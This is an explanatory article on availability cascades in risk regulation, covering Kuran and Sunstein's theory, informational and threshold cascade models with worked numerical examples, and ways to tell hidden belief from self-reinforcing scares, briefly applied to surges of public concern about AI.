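# Availability cascades in risk regulation and sudden surges of concern about AI

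## What an availability cascade is

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it. Each repetition makes the claim easier to recall, and people tend to believe what they recall easily, so they repeat it too. Scholars use the term mostly for public fears about health, safety and the environment. The concept helps explain how a whole country can become alarmed within months about a danger that few people had mentioned before.

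The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, published in the Stanford Law Review in 1999. The article combined psychological findings on how individuals judge probabilities with economic and sociological models of how people influence one another. Kuran and Sunstein asked why American regulators spent heavily on some minor hazards while far deadlier ones, such as poor diet, drew little attention. Their three main cases were the chemical waste under Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State; Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples; and the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. They thought the same process operated well outside risk regulation, and gave McCarthyism and the sudden fall of communism as examples.

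### The availability heuristic

The theory starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, people with several diabetic friends will probably give a higher estimate of how common diabetes is than people who know no diabetics.

The availability heuristic takes little effort and often works, since frequent things are usually easy to remember. It fails when examples come to mind easily for some other reason, such as press coverage. Kuran and Sunstein report that people greatly overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which the media cover heavily, and underestimate deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma. An availability error is a mistaken belief that comes from relying on the heuristic.

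In a typical laboratory study of such judgments, each subject works alone with information the experimenter controls, but outside the laboratory people get most of their examples from other people. In Kuran and Sunstein's example, American drivers had some 500,000 collisions with deer in 1996, in which 100 people died, yet Americans considered industrial waste dumps much more dangerous. Newspapers and television covered waste dumps heavily and seldom mentioned deer.

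The talk around a person affects what comes to mind, which shapes the person's judgment and what they then say to others. Because of this loop, two countries with the same scientific evidence can judge the same risk very differently. For instance, the French broadly accept nuclear power, while many Americans fear it. Sunstein (2005) returned to such national differences in *Precautions against What* and attributed them partly to the availability heuristic, especially where cascades reinforce it.

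### Why people join in

Kuran and Sunstein define an availability cascade as a "self-reinforcing process of collective belief formation" that begins when somebody expresses a perception and others respond. In their account, it combines two simpler processes. In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. For example, a resident who cannot interpret a soil analysis sees that her neighbors are frightened and reasons that they cannot all be wrong. In a reputational cascade, people voice a belief to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. A man who suspects that the fear is baseless says nothing at a public meeting because he does not want to seem callous about sick children.

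An example from the article shows how the two processes reinforce each other. A and B say that Love Canal is dangerous. C is unconvinced but agrees aloud because he fears seeming stupid or heartless. D finds three people who all seem alarmed and becomes sincerely alarmed herself, though she would have stayed calm if C had said what he thought. Kuran and Sunstein regard purely informational cascades as the exception, since most people want to be right and also want others to think well of them.

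People don't have to be foolish to take part in an availability cascade. Those who know little about a risk can reasonably follow others who seem to know more, and a person with no concern at all for reputation would be, in the article's terms, a sociopath. A cascade also doesn't have to affect everyone. People with good information of their own may hold out, and some cascades stay within one district or one circle of activists.

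An availability entrepreneur is a person or group that tries to start or prolong a cascade to advance a cause, selfish or altruistic. Such people may work in government, the press or a company, or from home. They publicize particular incidents and link them to painful memories, as when opponents of nuclear power warn of another Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. Companies that want limits on damages awards similarly publicize the most extravagant jury verdicts. Kuran and Sunstein think that many of these campaigners, perhaps most, more or less believe their own warnings, because they too judge risks by the examples that come to mind and spend their time among people who share their fears.

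### Private and public judgment

A person's private risk judgment is what that person thinks about a danger, and the public risk judgment is what the person says about it. When the two differ, Kuran and Sunstein call it falsification. Knowledge falsification means misstating in public what one believes to be true. An official does this when he endorses alarming reports about a waste site although he knows of data that undercut them. Preference falsification means stating in public a preference that one does not hold. The same official does this if he considers a plan to relocate the residents ludicrous but applauds it. Neither term implies blame. A novice who goes along with the experts at a meeting is also falsifying, and society may well benefit.

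Kuran had worked out this distinction a decade earlier, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), to explain why certain major revolutions took everyone by surprise. He argued that people who come to dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, so the government looks much more secure than it is. Then a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few more people dare to reveal their dislike, and support for the government crumbles. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he applied the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people had hidden their antipathy so thoroughly that they misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

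The argument depends on each person's threshold, the number of others who must speak before that person will. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, traces the idea to Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling and points out that two populations whose thresholds differ only slightly can end in opposite states, one silent and the other in open revolt. An observer who sees only the earlier silence cannot tell which population will revolt. Staying silent is also a burden. Kuran told the writer Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences, and that how much it burdens them varies with the person and the setting.

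In their 1999 article, Kuran and Sunstein argue that people at Love Canal who were calm hid their views and that part of the public alarm was pretense, whereas East Europeans had hidden their discontent until the uprising revealed it.

### Dangers that a cascade brings to light, and dangers that it hides

Popular accounts of the theory focus on scares. Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020) says an informational cascade works by supplying "plentiful but misleading information", which makes falsehood part of the definition. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen calls the theory the most important idea he has met in twenty years, and he opens with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with hobgoblins, most of them imaginary.

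A claim can be true and still spread by an availability cascade as Kuran and Sunstein define it. They also say that cascades can do good, and that campaigns to start them often bring benefits "by overcoming public torpor" and by opening debate on old problems that people rarely discuss. Their article can give a different impression because all three of its main cases are scares they considered overblown, and much of it is about ways to keep governments from acting on such scares.

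The argument rests on the problem of collective action, the difficulty of changing something that no one can change alone. Suppose that tobacco smoke bothers many people in restaurants, but anyone who complains about it seems prissy. One complaint will not change that, and the person who makes it bears all the disapproval. Availability entrepreneurs make complaining respectable for many people at once, sometimes by manipulative means. Kuran and Sunstein recalled that in the early 1970s few people thought second-hand smoke was a hazard, and those few could not ask a smoker to move without risking an angry or condescending reply. By 1999 smokers faced ostracism and most Americans thought second-hand smoke was harmful, though Kuran and Sunstein believed that many exaggerated the risk. Nonscientists became alarmed about the thinning of the ozone layer even more quickly. In both cases public opinion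 moved much faster than scientific evidence accumulated. The damage to the ozone layer was real, so a rapid change in public mood is poor evidence that people have imagined the danger.

The same process can hide a danger. Kuran and Sunstein observe that every availability cascade comes with an unavailability cascade, in which the opposing view drops out of public discussion as the other fills it. They describe a Love Canal resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting. She can share her doubts with skeptical neighbors and read skeptical editorials. As the weeks pass, she comes across fewer of either and starts to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins in the alarm, which leaves the remaining skeptics more isolated. Over a longer period, doubts that people were afraid to voice can disappear altogether.

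The same process can just as easily spread complacency. If the first reports about a contaminated site are reassuring, people who raise concerns look foolish, and the public hears almost nothing worrying. A resident who is privately alarmed may pretend to be calm because a prominent columnist has dismissed the danger and could damage her career. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein write that the process can reduce concern about very serious dangers, and that the resulting errors can account for large numbers of premature deaths.

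Kuran and Sunstein also give examples of the reverse process, in which people keep quiet about a real danger. If people treat women who report rape as promiscuous whiners, many rapes go unreported, the risk on a given campus looks low, and the next victim has even less reason to come forward. Or suppose that global warming is a serious problem, but that those who say so come to be seen as fanatics. People who privately agree with them will keep quiet, and the critical mass for action will take longer to form. Kuran and Sunstein documented no silenced danger as closely as they documented Love Canal, so their case for the reverse process rests more on the logic of the model than on history. Even so, public calm is weak evidence that people feel safe where sounding worried would damage their reputations.

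### Three readings of a surge

A surge is a rapid rise in publicly expressed concern, whatever its cause. On the hidden-belief reading, a surge reveals concern that people already held privately. This follows Kuran's account of revolutions, in which private opinion hardly changes and public opinion catches up with it once speaking out seems safe. On the cascade reading, people reacting to one another produce most of the surge. Public statements change first, and private judgments then follow, or stay the same where people are only pretending to share the concern. On the evidence reading, many people respond separately to the same new facts, and each would have become worried without hearing from the others.

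Kuran and Sunstein distinguish cascades from responses to evidence. If an event leads millions of people to "simultaneously and independently detect a serious risk", no cascade has taken place, even if the availability heuristic shaped every reaction. A cascade occurs when some people's alarm frightens others, whose alarm frightens still more people. The same event can produce both, and Kuran and Sunstein thought the crash of Flight 800 had set off a cascade very quickly.

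Hidden belief is harder to tell from a cascade, because hidden concern also comes out through people watching one another. Someone who will speak once ten others have spoken does so whether he has worried for years or has only just begun to worry. Kuran and Sunstein list the fall of communism among their examples of availability cascades, so their use of the term is broader than the one here, which contrasts a cascade with hidden belief. Telling the two apart requires knowing what people privately thought before the surge began, which public statements alone cannot establish.

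None of the three readings settles whether a danger is real. People can privately hold a mistaken fear for years, and people who adopt their neighbors' beliefs can turn out to be right. But the readings affect how much weight the expressed concern deserves. If people had been hiding their concern all along, the earlier quiet was misleading. If a cascade produced the concern, many people's worry may rest on what a few people knew. If people responded separately to evidence, each person's concern reflects their own judgment.

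Publicly expressed concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, when researchers and executives signed open letters about its dangers, and again in 2026, amid incidents involving AI systems, resignations from AI companies and calls to slow development. It is an open question which reading, or what mixture of them, fits each surge. According to Kuran and Sunstein, the key precondition for a mistaken informational cascade is that most citizens have little reliable information of their own, as is the case with AI. It is less clear that this is true of the researchers who build the systems, some of whom were among the first to speak.

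## How informational and reputational cascades work

Kuran and Sunstein described cascades in prose, but they drew on mathematical models that economists and sociologists had built earlier. The standard model of the informational cascade comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The simplest model of the reputational cascade is older, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter built it to explain why some crowds riot. Neither model includes the availability heuristic or covers how the two cascades reinforce each other, which is the center of Kuran and Sunstein's theory.

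### The informational cascade, step by step

In the 1992 model, people decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something, such as a new variety of seed corn. The model also applies to a waste site. Suppose a dump near a street is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and the households decide in turn whether to move away or stay. Leaving a harmless dump is as bad a mistake as staying beside a dangerous one. Before deciding, each household tests its soil with a cheap kit that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. The kits err independently of one another. The test result is the household's private signal. Neighbors can see who has moved, and in what order, but not what anyone's kit showed.

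Alice decides first and has only her own test result to go on. She moves if it shows danger and stays if it does not, so her neighbors can tell her result from her choice. Ben decides second. If his result agrees with hers, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he is back to even odds. In this version of the model, an undecided person tosses a fair coin.

Carla decides third. Suppose Alice and Ben have both moved. Carla knows that Alice's kit showed danger. Ben's probably did too, though he may have had a reassuring result and moved on a coin toss, so Carla puts the chance of danger at 75 percent before she looks at her own test. If her kit shows clean soil, the chance falls to 57 percent, which is still more than half, so she moves. If her kit shows danger, she also moves. She is in an informational cascade, which Bikhchandani and colleagues define as the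 point at which a person's action no longer depends on their own signal.

Dev, who comes fourth, learns nothing from Carla's departure, because she would have left whatever her kit showed. He is in the same position she was, so he leaves too, as does every household after him. The whole street may empty because of two soil tests, or even one, although every household has reasoned correctly and together they hold enough test results to settle the matter.

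If Alice and Ben choose differently, their kits must have given opposite results, which cancel out. Carla is then in Alice's position, Dev is in Ben's, and the process starts again.

### How often the crowd is wrong

Suppose that the dump is dangerous. Alice's and Ben's kits are both right in 49 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7), and both households move. Both kits are wrong in 9 percent of cases, and both households stay. In the remaining 42 percent the kits disagree, so Ben tosses his coin. Half the time he copies Alice, whose kit is equally likely to be right or wrong in these cases. That adds 10.5 percentage points each to the chance that both move and the chance that both stay.

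After two households, a correct cascade has begun in 59.5 percent of cases, a wrong one in 19.5 percent, and none in 21 percent. The figures are the same for a harmless dump, except that staying is then the correct choice. If no cascade has begun, the next two households face the same odds, so in the long run about 75 percent of cascades are correct (59.5 divided by 79) and about 25 percent are wrong. A cascade is also almost certain to begin soon, since the chance that ten households decide without starting one is about 1 in 2,400.

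If the kits have accuracy *p*, then after two households the chance of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1)/2, the chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2, and the chance of no cascade is *p*(1 − *p*). In the long run, the chance of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1)/[2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

A household that relied only on its own test kit would be right 70 percent of the time, and watching its neighbors' choices as well adds only five percentage points. If the households had posted their test results publicly, later ones would have been almost certain of the truth. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of such models, calculate that people who see only one another's choices get less than half the benefit of sharing their evidence, however good that evidence is. With kits that are right 70 percent of the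 time, they get less than a fifth.

These figures depend on the coin toss. A different rule for undecided households changes them considerably, as the table shows for the same kits.

| An undecided household | After two households: correct / wrong / no cascade | In the long run: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 59.5% / 19.5% / 21% | 75% / 25% |
| trusts its own kit | 49% / 9% / 42% | 84% / 16% |
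| copies the household before it | 70% / 30% / 0% | 70% / 30% |

The households on the street do best as a group when undecided people follow their own evidence, because later households can then infer two results from the first two choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore point out that slightly overconfident people can improve a group's decisions, since they give their own evidence too much weight and their choices reveal it to others.

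Instead of tossing a coin, undecided people might always move to be safe. If the dump is dangerous, the street then empties in 89 percent of cases, but if it is harmless, the street empties needlessly in 38 percent, up from 25 percent with the coin toss. Averaged over both kinds of dump, the outcome is still correct 75 percent of the time. This caution gives people no better information and reduces missed dangers only by increasing false alarms.

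Cascades can occur even when a test has more than two possible results. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that when signals take a limited number of values and none is conclusive, a cascade is almost certain to begin eventually, under mild technical conditions. The proof is by contradiction. If people far down the line were still relying on their own signals, the earlier choices would have revealed so much evidence that anyone who saw them would be almost sure of the truth, and one more inconclusive signal could not change that person's mind.

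### Why the agreement is fragile

A thousand departures in a cascade carry no more information than the first two, because everyone after Ben was copying. Suppose the health department publishes a test that shows the soil is clean and, like the household kits, is right 70 percent of the time. The next household starts from a 75 percent chance of danger, and the official test lowers it to 57 percent. If the household's own kit shows danger, the household moves. If the kit shows clean soil, the chance of danger falls to 36 percent, and the household stays. People are using their own evidence again, so their choices inform their neighbors. An official test that was right only 58 percent of the time would also have ended the copying.

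People's suspicion that conditions have changed can have the same effect. In an example from the survey, there is a 10 percent chance that the right answer is decided again after 100 people have chosen, and so a 5 percent chance that it changes. Because it might have changed, the next person consults her own signal, and the majority ends up switching sides more than 9 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes. Bikhchandani and colleagues offered this in 1992 as an explanation of fads.

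They contrasted informational cascades with agreement that rests on punishment, a taste for conformity, or the practical benefits of doing what others do. Such agreement becomes harder to upset as more people join, whereas an informational cascade is as easy to upset after a million people as after three. Their historical examples are much weaker than the mathematics. For instance, they suggested that Iowa farmers, who waited an average of nine years to plant hybrid corn after hearing of it, were in a cascade of rejection that new information later ended. Farmers who were simply waiting to see several of their neighbors' harvests would have behaved the same way.

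Because cascades are fragile, new public evidence can correct mistaken ones. In one calculation, with signals that are right 75 percent of the time, the thousandth person has an 81 percent chance of being in a correct cascade if no public evidence appears. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises that chance to 86 percent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 percent.

But a weak public signal at the start can do harm, because people may follow it at once and never reveal what they know. The same happens when the first person to choose is known to be slightly better informed than the rest. If Alice's kit were right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, Ben and everybody after him would always defer to her. The street would then be right 71 percent of the time instead of 75. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court guarded against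 this problem by voting from most junior to most senior, so that junior judges could not follow their elders.

### What later theory changed

Much of the later work examines how far these results depend on the model's simplicity. One important assumption is that no private signal is very strong. The economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that a group of this kind eventually learns the truth if and only if there is no limit to how strong its members' private signals can be. In that case, however many people have moved, somebody will come along with evidence strong enough to justify staying, and the others will notice. According to the survey, this result probably settles little in practice, because nobody can tell by observation whether extremely strong signals are very rare or do not exist, and learning that depends on them may be so slow that it looks like no learning at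 all.

People reveal more of what they know when they can adjust their behavior by small degrees than when they can only move or stay. But adding a third option can make things worse. Suppose households could also choose a halfway measure, such as renting a room elsewhere, and large mistakes were much worse for them than small ones. With kits that are right 70 percent of the time, Alice would take the halfway measure whatever her kit showed, and everyone after her would learn nothing. Five options work much better than three in this case. Public opinion about a risk often takes the form of a petition that people either sign or leave unsigned, so others learn very little about how worried each signer is.

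Other changes to the model make learning worse. If the kits cost anything, Ben will not buy one, because copying Alice would not be a mistake whatever his test showed. Nobody else will buy one either, so the whole street will depend on a single test. The same pattern appears in several more elaborate models in the survey, where having to spend even a little money or effort on gathering evidence stops a group from learning the truth. This supports Kuran and Sunstein's account, in which ordinary citizens rarely study the science of a chemical spill because they would need long training to understand it.

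Cascades also depend on what people can observe about one another. In one model in the survey, people see how many others have adopted something, but not how many have considered and declined it or how many have chosen before them. Only adoption can then cascade, and in a large population it is certain to, whether or not adoption is right. Something similar holds for alarm, since frightened people give interviews and sign petitions while calm people mostly do nothing that others would notice. The result changes if people know roughly how many others have already faced the choice, because a small number of alarms is then reassuring.

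For the study of public fear, the most important revision to the 1992 model allows for people who don't notice how much others are copying. In the 1992 model, everyone recognizes when a person is merely copying and gives that person's choice no weight. In practice, people often treat each voice as an independent judgment, even when all the voices go back to the same source. The economist Aislinn Bohren modeled such people in 2016. If they underestimate the copying badly enough, they take each new follower as further evidence and grow steadily more certain, sometimes of something false. Their agreement gets firmer with time, whereas agreement in the 1992 model stays fragile. Whether modest new evidence can correct a mistaken fear therefore depends on how well people understand where their neighbors' beliefs came from, which is a question for experiments more than for theory.

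### Thresholds and the reputational cascade

Granovetter's (1978) model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* shows how a reputational cascade works, although he did not discuss reputation as such. A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of acting start to outweigh the costs for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, in which the danger of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Voicing an unpopular opinion is similar, because disapproval is easier to bear when many others are saying the same thing.

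In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 starts to riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still riots but nobody joins. Although the two crowds are almost identical, Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what a crowd does.

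In general, if *r* is the share of people now acting and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*, then *F*(*r*) is the share who will act next, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. Granovetter applied this rule to thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25 people in 100. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, the process stops with about four people acting. If it is 13, nearly everyone ends up acting. An opinion survey would have trouble detecting such a small difference.

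People with the same threshold can have different reasons for holding back. Of two people who each need to hear 60 others before speaking, one may be deeply worried but very timid, while the other may have no opinion and only want to fit in. Granovetter noted that such people need not share the same politics. People in his model also do not learn anything. All 100 may end up shouting without changing their minds, whereas households in an informational cascade sincerely revise their beliefs. The threshold model therefore fits equally well Kuran's revolutionaries, who had long hated the regime, and people who feign concern about a waste site.

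Kuran and Sunstein give an example of a reputational cascade. A waste spill occurs, and ambitious journalists or politicians denounce the company responsible. The first people to hear the criticism join in because doing so makes them look virtuous. Their criticism draws the attention of others, who join in turn, until the campaign has reached everyone who cares enough about their reputation. Kuran and Sunstein add that the pressure depends on more than the number of critics. Five people who insist that an act is a crime against future generations may exert more pressure than fifty who express mild concern, and a senior official exerts more than a clerk. People who dissent have to explain themselves at length, while people who agree do not, so some skeptics go along just to be left alone. Others go along as a form of what the article calls reputational insurance. For example, an official who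 thinks a spill is harmless may sound worried in case the public later decides that it was harmful.

### How feigned alarm becomes evidence

Kuran and Sunstein's main addition is the link between the two processes. In their Love Canal example, C feigns alarm to avoid seeming heartless, and D takes C's alarm as a sign of danger. The soil kits can illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose D has no kit and hears three neighbors say the dump is dangerous. If she believes each is reporting an independent test that is right 70 percent of the time, she should put the chance of danger at 93 percent. If C was pretending, she has heard only two real reports, which justify 84 percent. If B was pretending too, she has heard only one, which justifies 70 percent. D would have overestimated the strength of her evidence even if the dump turned out to be dangerous.

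A careful listener in D's position would give little weight to a statement that everyone would make regardless of what they knew, and more weight to dissent, since dissenters risk their reputations. Kuran and Sunstein argue that people often sense the pressure on others but don't discount enough for it. They also cite findings that people come to believe a claim when they hear it repeatedly, even from the same person, and they attribute this to the availability heuristic. If they are right, one determined campaigner can partly take the place of several independent witnesses. The argument is plausible and resembles Bohren's result about people who overlook copying, but it depends on how people listen. Psychologists have tested parts of it in laboratories.

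Both models also help explain why doubt disappears from public discussion. When a skeptic falls silent, other people lose a signal that the prevailing belief may be wrong, and the remaining skeptics see fewer dissenters and become more afraid to speak.

Informational and reputational influences sometimes work against each other. If a powerful lobbyist with a reputation for dishonesty announces that a spill is safe, people may privately become more suspicious of the spill but more willing to call it safe in public, because they expect the lobbyist to reward them for saying so.

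The 1999 article has no formal model of the combined process and proves none of this. The 1992 model proves that careful people who see only one another's choices will soon start to copy and will sometimes all be wrong. Granovetter's model proves that a slight change in one person can completely change a crowd's behavior. Kuran and Sunstein rely on verbal arguments for everything that connects the two, including how feigned alarm affects sincere listeners, how critics are silenced, how the availability heuristic contributes, and how campaigners influence the process.

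The survey includes a model that partly combines the two kinds of cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues add to the basic model a small bonus for choosing what the majority has chosen so far, and a matching penalty for choosing the opposite. They do not describe this as reputation, but approval and disapproval would work in the same way. However small the bonus, when Ben's kit contradicts Alice's, he now copies her instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him copies her too, which lowers the street's long-run accuracy from 75 to 70 percent.

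Their formula also implies that the bonus and the penalty can eventually outweigh any evidence. Suppose each amounts to a thousandth of the value of being right for every household in the majority's lead. Once the households that have moved outnumber those that have stayed by more than 500, the next household will move even if it knows for certain that the dump is harmless. No scientific report can then change what people do, though it may change what they think. Kuran and Sunstein write both that cascades are fragile and that the resulting delusions may last indefinitely. Both can be true if agreement that began with copying becomes durable once people also fear being penalized for dissenting.

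### Conditions for a cascade, and opinions that differ on the same facts

Kuran and Sunstein argue that a cascade requires more than a public with little first-hand knowledge. People must also differ in how readily they respond to others, because of their prior beliefs, sources, friends, or concern for reputation. If everyone responded identically, they would all change their minds at once, which Kuran and Sunstein would call a collective shift by independent people rather than a cascade. A reputational cascade also requires many people to be willing to adjust what they say to protect their standing.

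A cascade also will not spread through a community whose members have such different assumptions that each considers the others' judgments irrelevant. More often, distrust divides a society into groups, each with its own cascades. One group may become sure that global warming is a fraud while another becomes sure that all pesticides are deadly.

A cascade also needs a receptive public. Kuran and Sunstein thought that Americans in the 1990s were much more likely to become alarmed about nuclear power than about sugar, since everyone can see how inconvenient it would be to give up sugar. They compare the dangers a public is ready to fear at a given time to a market in which availability entrepreneurs compete. The side with less money and fewer votes can still win if it chooses its moment well, and afterward it will seem to have been the stronger side all along. The theory is hard to test on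 past events because almost any successful campaign can be said to have met a receptive public.

Kuran and Sunstein also claim that the same objective information can sustain very different patterns of belief, depending on whether a cascade occurs and which one. Economists call such outcomes multiple equilibria, meaning that each is stable once reached. For example, Granovetter's altered crowd, with nobody at threshold 1, is stable with one rioter. But if an outsider joins the instigator, the two people with threshold 2 will join, and then everyone else will. If the outsider then goes home, the riot continues, because everyone still sees enough others rioting to meet their threshold. The same 100 people can remain almost entirely peaceful or all riot, depending on whether one outsider briefly joins. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling,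 who worked on a general model of critical mass at about the same time as Granovetter, also found that a single population could settle at several different levels of participation.

The 1992 model supports a weaker version of the claim. If the first two kits show danger and the next two show clean soil, everyone on the street moves away, but if the same four results come in the opposite order, everyone stays. The order of events can therefore decide what a community believes. But an informational cascade is easy to upset, so this model alone cannot explain why two countries would disagree about nuclear power for decades while reading the same studies. Lasting disagreement also requires something like a penalty for dissent or people who mistake copying for independent judgment.

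Kuran and Sunstein's evidence from everyday life is suggestive at best. They observe that law students at Chicago seem to express different political convictions from those at Yale, Columbia or Stanford, and suggest that students at each school learn which opinions their classmates reward. They concede that this explanation works only if the schools admit similar students to begin with. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because countries may differ in their energy supplies, trust in government and past accidents as well as in the cascades they have had.

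### The social amplification of risk

A decade before Kuran and Sunstein wrote, Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues offered another account of why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and large economic losses. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) borrows its central image from communications engineering. Information about a hazard passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, journalists, public agencies, activist groups and networks of friends. Each station may strengthen some signals and weaken others before passing them on. The volume of information matters, as do how disputed and dramatic it is and what it symbolizes to the people who receive it.

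In a second stage, people respond to the strengthened or weakened message, and their responses have further effects. Property prices fall, lawsuits begin, legislatures pass new rules, and the public may become suspicious of other technologies or the whole industry. Kasperson and colleagues compared these effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. They also allowed for the opposite case, which they called attenuation, in which the public pays little attention to a hazard that experts consider serious.

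Both accounts give the press and campaigners an important role, and both allow for neglected dangers as well as exaggerated ones. The amplification framework is broader, since it traces a hazard through to its effects on markets and law and covers the institutions that handle information in more detail. However, it is more a list of places to look than a theory of what will happen. It has no rule for how one person's response depends on how many others have responded, so it cannot predict when a small event will set off a large reaction or when widespread alarm will suddenly subside. The cascade models have such rules but leave out nearly everything about the institutions.

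The amplification metaphor also implies an original signal that later stations make louder or softer, and in practice that signal is usually the experts' estimate of the risk. This is a problem when experts disagree. Kuran and Sunstein also rely on experts when they call a particular scare overblown, but their definition of an availability cascade doesn't depend on expert estimates, because it describes how a belief spreads. They also distinguish what people think from what they say. A researcher using the amplification framework could record growing public concern in detail and still not know whether people had become more worried or only more willing to say so.

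## How to tell hidden belief from a self-reinforcing scare

A rising curve of public concern shows that more people are saying they are worried. They may say so because they have worried for years, their neighbors persuaded them, they fear disapproval, or they have seen new evidence, and the curve can look the same in every case. A steep rise does not identify the cause either. In Granovetter's model, a small difference in thresholds can change the number of people who act from four to nearly everyone in the crowd, and a shocking news report can have an equally sudden effect. Kuran and Sunstein warned policymakers that if 80 percent of Americans support a massive program to clean up a waste site, one cannot infer that the program would please even a majority, or that it would keep its support if people could speak without risk to their reputations.

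### Four explanations for the same rise

Imagine a village of 100 adults below an old dam. In March, five of them say publicly that the dam is unsafe. In April, the local newspaper prints a photograph of a crack in the wall, and by June, 60 publicly say the dam is unsafe. If a researcher also surveyed the villagers anonymously in March and June, the results would depend on what caused the rise.

| Cause of the rise | Alarmed in public, March → June | Alarmed in the anonymous survey, March → June | Newly worried | Already worried, now saying so | Pretending |
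|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden belief | 5 → 60 | 60 → 60 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Purely reputational cascade | 5 → 60 | 10 → 10 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Informational cascade | 5 → 60 | 10 → 60 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Shared response to evidence | 5 → 60 | 10 → 60 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

If the belief was hidden, 60 villagers were worried all along. Perhaps the company that runs the dam is the main employer, and people were afraid to criticize it until the photograph appeared. In a purely reputational cascade, only ten were ever worried, and by June 50 calm people pretend to be alarmed so that their neighbors won't think them careless about children's lives. In an informational cascade, those 50 become sincerely worried because others seem to be, whereas in a shared response to evidence they do so because each of them has looked at the photograph.

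The three columns on the right come from arithmetic. The rise in public alarm equals the rise in private alarm, plus the number who were worried but silent in March, plus the number who were pretending in June. The same sum applies to real surges, which are probably mixtures. If the survey found 30 worried villagers in March and 45 in June, then 15 were newly worried, 25 had been silent and 15 were pretending, which adds up to the rise of 55 in public alarm. These are net figures, so the totals would not show it if ten calm villagers feigned alarm in June while ten worried employees of the dam company kept quiet.

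A survey taken only in June would find 60 worried villagers in every case except the reputational cascade. Only the March survey can identify hidden belief, and nobody can run it later. Asking people in June what they thought in March is a poor substitute, because by then having worried early earns them credit. Kuran and Sunstein observe that an official who conceals her opinion of a spill gives up the chance to be known as one of the first to judge it correctly, and people who missed a danger may want that credit too. To find out whether concern about AI was hidden, researchers need surveys from before 2023 and before 2026.

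The example also assumes that everyone's public position is known, but most people never sign a petition or speak to a reporter. A count of articles or signatures covers only the most vocal people, so comparing it with a survey of the whole population can suggest a gap between public and private judgment that does not exist. Kuran and Sunstein proposed publishing anonymous surveys next to surveys that are not anonymous. If researchers asked similar samples the same question both ways, the difference between the answers would show how much people adjust what they say when they can be identified.

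### Telling imitation from a shared response

An informational cascade and a shared response to evidence produce the same survey results because 50 villagers sincerely change their minds in both cases. Kuran and Sunstein count only the first as a cascade, since independent reactions to an event affect the outcome "directly, without triggering reactions by others." The clearest example of an independent reaction is the fear a person feels on meeting a leopard, whether or not anyone else seems alarmed.

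One clue is the order in which people became worried. In an informational cascade, alarm spreads between people who know one another, and most of those who join can name somebody who was worried before them. If the villagers responded separately to the photograph, the order depends on when each of them saw it, and people who never speak to one another may become worried on the same morning. A gradual rise in concern fits either explanation, since people differ in how readily they follow others and in when they read the news.

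The order in which people become concerned is hard to interpret because friends and neighbors resemble one another. The economist Charles Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the general difficulty the reflection problem. He showed that a researcher who sees only how behavior is distributed in a population cannot tell whether a group influences its members without already knowing who belongs to which group. Even then, whether the researcher can tell depends on how the traits that define the groups relate to the traits that affect behavior directly. In a lecture, Manski (2006) distinguished endogenous effects, in which people are more likely to do something the more common it is in their group, from correlated effects, in which members of a group act alike because they face similar circumstances.

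Suppose all the worried villagers live on the three lowest streets. They may have frightened one another, or each household may have realized that its own house would flood. If all the houses on a street stand at the same height, comparing streets cannot separate the two explanations. It would help to find a family on a low street who know none of their neighbors, or a family on the hill whose friends all live on the low streets. If the first family is worried and the second is calm, the villagers were probably responding more to the flood risk than to one another.

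Researchers can also ask people what they have seen. If most of the worried villagers have studied the photograph or walked up to look at the wall, a shared response is plausible. If two have looked and the rest heard about it from neighbors, the village is relying on two people's judgment. But few villagers know whether a crack in an old wall is serious, so even some who have looked may be frightened only because their neighbors are. According to Kuran and Sunstein, people get the comparisons they use to interpret a risk largely from conversation and the press. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each person became worried before or after learning what others thought, though people may not remember.

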